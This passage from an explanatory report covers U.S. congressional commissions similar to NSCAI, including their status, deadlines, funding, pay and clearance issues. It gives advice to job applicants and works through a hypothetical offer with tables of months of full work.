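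The lawsuit created work for the staff but also gave some of them useful experience. The general counsel's duties included overseeing the response to records requests. SCSP's biography of Ponmakha credits her with keeping the commission in compliance with the advisory committee law, which the commission had argued in court did not apply to it. The released emails omit staff names, so the disclosures probably embarrassed few staff members personally.

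EPIC also criticized the final report for proposing no binding limits on AI and for not endorsing a ban on autonomous weapons. The commission did recommend several safeguards, including mandatory risk assessments, an independent auditor, and a task force to consider legal restrictions. A former staff member who applied to a civil liberties group might have had to defend the commission's record. In national security circles, that record was probably no obstacle. The commission's reputation did not obviously damage any of the known careers, but anyone it did hurt is likely to be among the people who are hardest to trace.

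## What similar jobs exist now, and how can an offer be judged?

As of December 2026, the closest equivalent to an NSCAI job is a job at the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), but it published its main report in April 2025 and may close soon. Members of Congress have proposed commissions on AI and the economy, on quantum technology, and on emerging technology in general, but none of these proposals seems to have become law. Anyone offered a job at a commission like these should find out when it closes, how much time they would have to work on its main report, and where they could go afterward.

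### Current and proposed commissions

| Commission | Status in December 2026 | Reporting schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging Biotechnology | Operating | Main report published April 2025 |
| Economy of the Future | Bill introduced March 2026 | Final report 13 months after the bill becomes law |
| American Quantum Information Science and Technology Dominance | Bill introduced May 2025 | Final report about 25 months after the bill becomes law |
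| Emerging Science and Technology | Amendment proposed June 2026, apparently not adopted | A report every year |

NSCEB is an advisory body in the legislative branch that studies what biotechnology means for national security. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, chairs it, and its members also include others from both houses and outside experts. NSCEB's June press release, *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026), calls the commission "time-limited" but gives no closing date. The commission was still working in the fall, and published a paper on fertilizer supply on October 15 (Bergeson, 2026, *NSCEB Publishes Paper on How Biotechnology Can Secure America's Fertilizer Supply*).

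Some of the policy NSCEB follows concerns AI. In its press release, NSCEB welcomes a section of the Senate committee's defense bill that would make the Pentagon develop a framework for judging the biosecurity risks of AI models and stop it from buying models that don't fit the framework. Someone interested in AI and biological weapons could find relevant work there, but if they joined now they would mostly be promoting recommendations that other people had written.

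The proposal most directly about AI is the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican. The commission would recommend laws to deal with the economic changes that AI causes, on subjects including education, retraining, unemployment insurance and taxes. An interim report estimating job changes in each industry over five and ten years would be due seven months after the bill became law. The final report would follow six months later, and the commission would close 120 days after delivering it.

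The U.S. Senate's *Quantum Leadership in Emerging Applications and Policy Act of 2025* (2025), known as the Quantum LEAP Act, is closer to the law that created NSCAI. Its commission would study research, investment, supply chains and the workforce for quantum technology. It would have a year to produce an interim report and two years for the final one, and its reports could include a classified annex. Both bills went to the Senate Commerce Committee on introduction.

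In June 2026 Representative Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, proposed an amendment to the House's fiscal 2027 defense bill that would create a Congressional National Security Commission on Emerging Science and Technology. The commissioners would serve staggered terms and report every year, which suggests a standing body, so its staff jobs might not have a fixed end date.

The full House probably never voted on Houlahan's proposal. The House Rules Committee put the defense bill under a structured rule, which allows only amendments the committee has approved. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists the amendments for debate and includes none from Houlahan, although it skips number 43. House and Senate negotiators could still add a commission to the final law. They had probably not finished by November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*,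 a summary of the Senate's spending bill, still cited the defense act by its bill number.

Any of the three proposals that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will die. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, but it would have to start over. Even if one became law, hiring would take more time. The Economy of the Future bill allows 45 days to appoint commissioners and 60 days to hold a first meeting, and NSCAI's commissioners first met almost seven months after Trump signed the law. Someone who needs a job in early 2027 should not wait for any of these commissions.

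### How much commissions differ

Of the 174 commissions that the Congressional Research Service counts from 1989 to 2025, some had few or no full-time staff, while the 9/11 Commission had 80 full-time paid employees. NSCAI's staff size was somewhere in between. A commission on the cost of higher education had less than six months to deliver its final report, while one on antitrust law had at least three years. Costs have ranged from several hundred thousand dollars to more than $10 million. An analyst on a very small staff might draft much of the report, while one on a large staff might spend a year on part of a chapter.

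Commissions also differ in how much Congress has to do about their advice. The law usually doesn't require a reply. The main exception is military base closures. Congress set up commissions on these five times, and once the president approved a list of closures, it took effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the whole list. The Economy of the Future bill is weaker, but it would require four cabinet secretaries to each send Congress an assessment of the final report within 60 days. Staff gain experience even if their report is ignored, but an ignored report is less likely to create jobs like the one Tess deBlanc-Knowles took on the research resource task force.

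The Cyberspace Solarium Commission is probably the best comparison with NSCAI. The same 2018 defense act created both, and the Solarium Commission's job was to work out how the United States should defend itself against cyberattacks. Congress adopted its proposal for a national cyber director, and Chris Inglis, one of the commissioners, became the first. When the commission closed in 2021, its executive director, Mark Montgomery, continued its work through CSC 2.0, a project at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

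Both NSCAI and the Solarium Commission had a successor led by the former executive director. But CSC 2.0 was a project inside an existing think tank, so it probably offered far fewer jobs than SCSP. NSCEB is still open, and it is unclear where its staff will go or whether anyone will fund a successor. NSCAI and the Solarium Commission are well known partly because they did well. Most of the 174 commissions probably had no successor like SCSP, so an applicant should not count on one unless someone has already agreed to fund it.

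### What to ask before accepting

An applicant needs two dates, the deadline for the final report and the day the commission closes. NSCAI had seven months between them, and the Economy of the Future bill allows about four. Staff do most of the research and writing before the report, and most of the promotion and job hunting after it. Either date can move. Congress gave NSCAI an extra year, and the House's fiscal 2027 defense bill included a section that would change the deadline for the Afghanistan War Commission's final report. One amendment in the House Republican Cloakroom list would have struck that section and kept the existing deadline. Planning around the date already in law is safer than relying on an extension that the executive director expects.

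A commission's funding matters as much as its dates. Congress often authorizes spending in one law and provides the money in another, so a commission can be created before it can pay anyone. The Economy of the Future bill avoids this by providing $5.25 million itself. That is roughly $310,000 a month over about 17 months, compared with about $455,000 a month from NSCAI's initial $10 million over 22 months. On that smaller budget, the new commission would need a smaller staff than NSCAI or more people on loan from agencies.

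Pay limits are generous but are a poor guide to an actual offer. The Economy of the Future bill caps staff pay at level V of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees. That is one step below level IV, which the Congressional Research Service puts at $197,200 in 2026. The Quantum LEAP bill uses the same pay rules as NSCAI, where actual pay could be well below the limit.

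Waiting for a security clearance can take up much of a short appointment. Applicants should ask whether the job requires one, whether they can start without it, and what they would work on while waiting. The Quantum LEAP bill requires the House and Senate security offices to speed up clearances for the commission's staff, but sets no time limit. A commission on taxes and retraining would need far less classified material, so an outside hire might be able to do the full job from the first week.

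Applicants should also agree early on how they can describe their work. The Economy of the Future bill would exempt its commission from both the Freedom of Information Act and the open-meetings law, so outsiders could not obtain the kind of records NSCAI had to release. Applicants could ask for permission to publish under their own names, or at least for a list of the staff who worked on each chapter. A written agreement would be best, since the person who made the promise may leave before the commission closes.

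The executive director may matter more than the commission's subject, since many of NSCAI's staff followed their director to SCSP. Before accepting, an applicant should talk to people who have worked for the director, preferably including someone who left, and ask whether the director helped them find their next job. The commissioners' business interests are also worth checking. The Economy of the Future bill bars congressional leaders from appointing anyone with a personal or financial interest in the commission's work. If enforced strictly, that rule would have kept several commissioners off NSCAI.

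None of NSCAI's commissioners was a sitting member of Congress. Under the Senate bills, the quantum commission would have at least four legislators among its 12 members, and the economy commission would have four among its ten voting members. Legislators can introduce a commission's recommendations themselves, and commission staff would get to know their offices while drafting the recommendations. But busy legislators might leave the work to their own aides. An applicant could ask how often the members attend meetings and who writes the draft legislation.

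A commission job is also less partisan than working for a single legislator, which helps someone who may later want to work for either party. The economy commission would have one co-chair from each party. But a bipartisan structure doesn't guarantee a competent staff, and the Congressional Research Service notes a complaint that members of Congress use commission positions to return political favors. It also doesn't guarantee that a commission will easily become law. A commission that relies on the yearly defense bill, as NSCAI did, needs support from both parties, and the House passed its fiscal 2027 bill by only 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

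Civil servants should ask whether they would be on detail or would transfer to the commission's payroll. Under the Economy of the Future bill, detailees keep "the rights, status, and privileges" of their regular jobs without interruption. The bill doesn't mention a right to return to the old job for people who transfer, so a detail looks safer. The Quantum LEAP bill also allows details and uses NSCAI's pay rules, but anyone planning to transfer should get their agency to confirm in writing that NSCAI's return rights apply too. An outside hire can ask their current employer for unpaid leave instead of resigning.

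### A hypothetical offer

Suppose a commission lasts 30 months and must deliver its final report at the end of month 24. A researcher who joins at the end of month 12 has 18 months left. Getting a clearance takes five months. An outside hire sets aside the last four months to look for work, while a civil servant with return rights sets aside one month to arrange the move back. These numbers are invented, and real clearances can be faster or slower.

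"Full work" here means months in which the researcher has a clearance and is not looking for a job.

| Hypothetical researcher | Months remaining | Waiting for clearance | Arranging next job | Full work | Full work before the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside hire, no clearance | 18 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Outside hire, already cleared | 18 | 0 | 4 | 14 | 12 |
| Civil servant, no clearance | 18 | 5 | 1 | 12 | 7 |
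| Civil servant, already cleared | 18 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 12 |

An outside hire without a clearance would get only nine months of full work from an 18-month job. Return rights would add three months, all after the report. A clearance is therefore worth more than return rights to someone who wants to influence the report, but not to someone whose main concern is a gap in pay they can't afford.

The table somewhat understates how much work the outside hire can do, because people without a clearance can still do unclassified research and few people spend all day looking for a job. If the researcher works at half capacity during those nine months, the total rises from 9 months to 13.5. The wait might hardly matter on an unclassified project, but it could rule out most of the useful work on the classified annex.

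Joining earlier helps a great deal. If the same outside hire had started at the end of month 3, they would have 18 months of full work, 16 of them before the report. At the proposed economy commission, someone hired three months after the bill became law would have ten months until the final report and about four more until closure. If the job needed no clearance, they could work fully on the report for all ten months, then look for their next job. That shorter job could be a better offer than the 18-month job.

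For an outside researcher without a clearance, the 18-month offer is worth taking if it includes substantial unclassified work from the start and they have savings or a job to return to. Otherwise, it would be better to ask for a role on an unclassified part of the report or look for a commission that is just starting.
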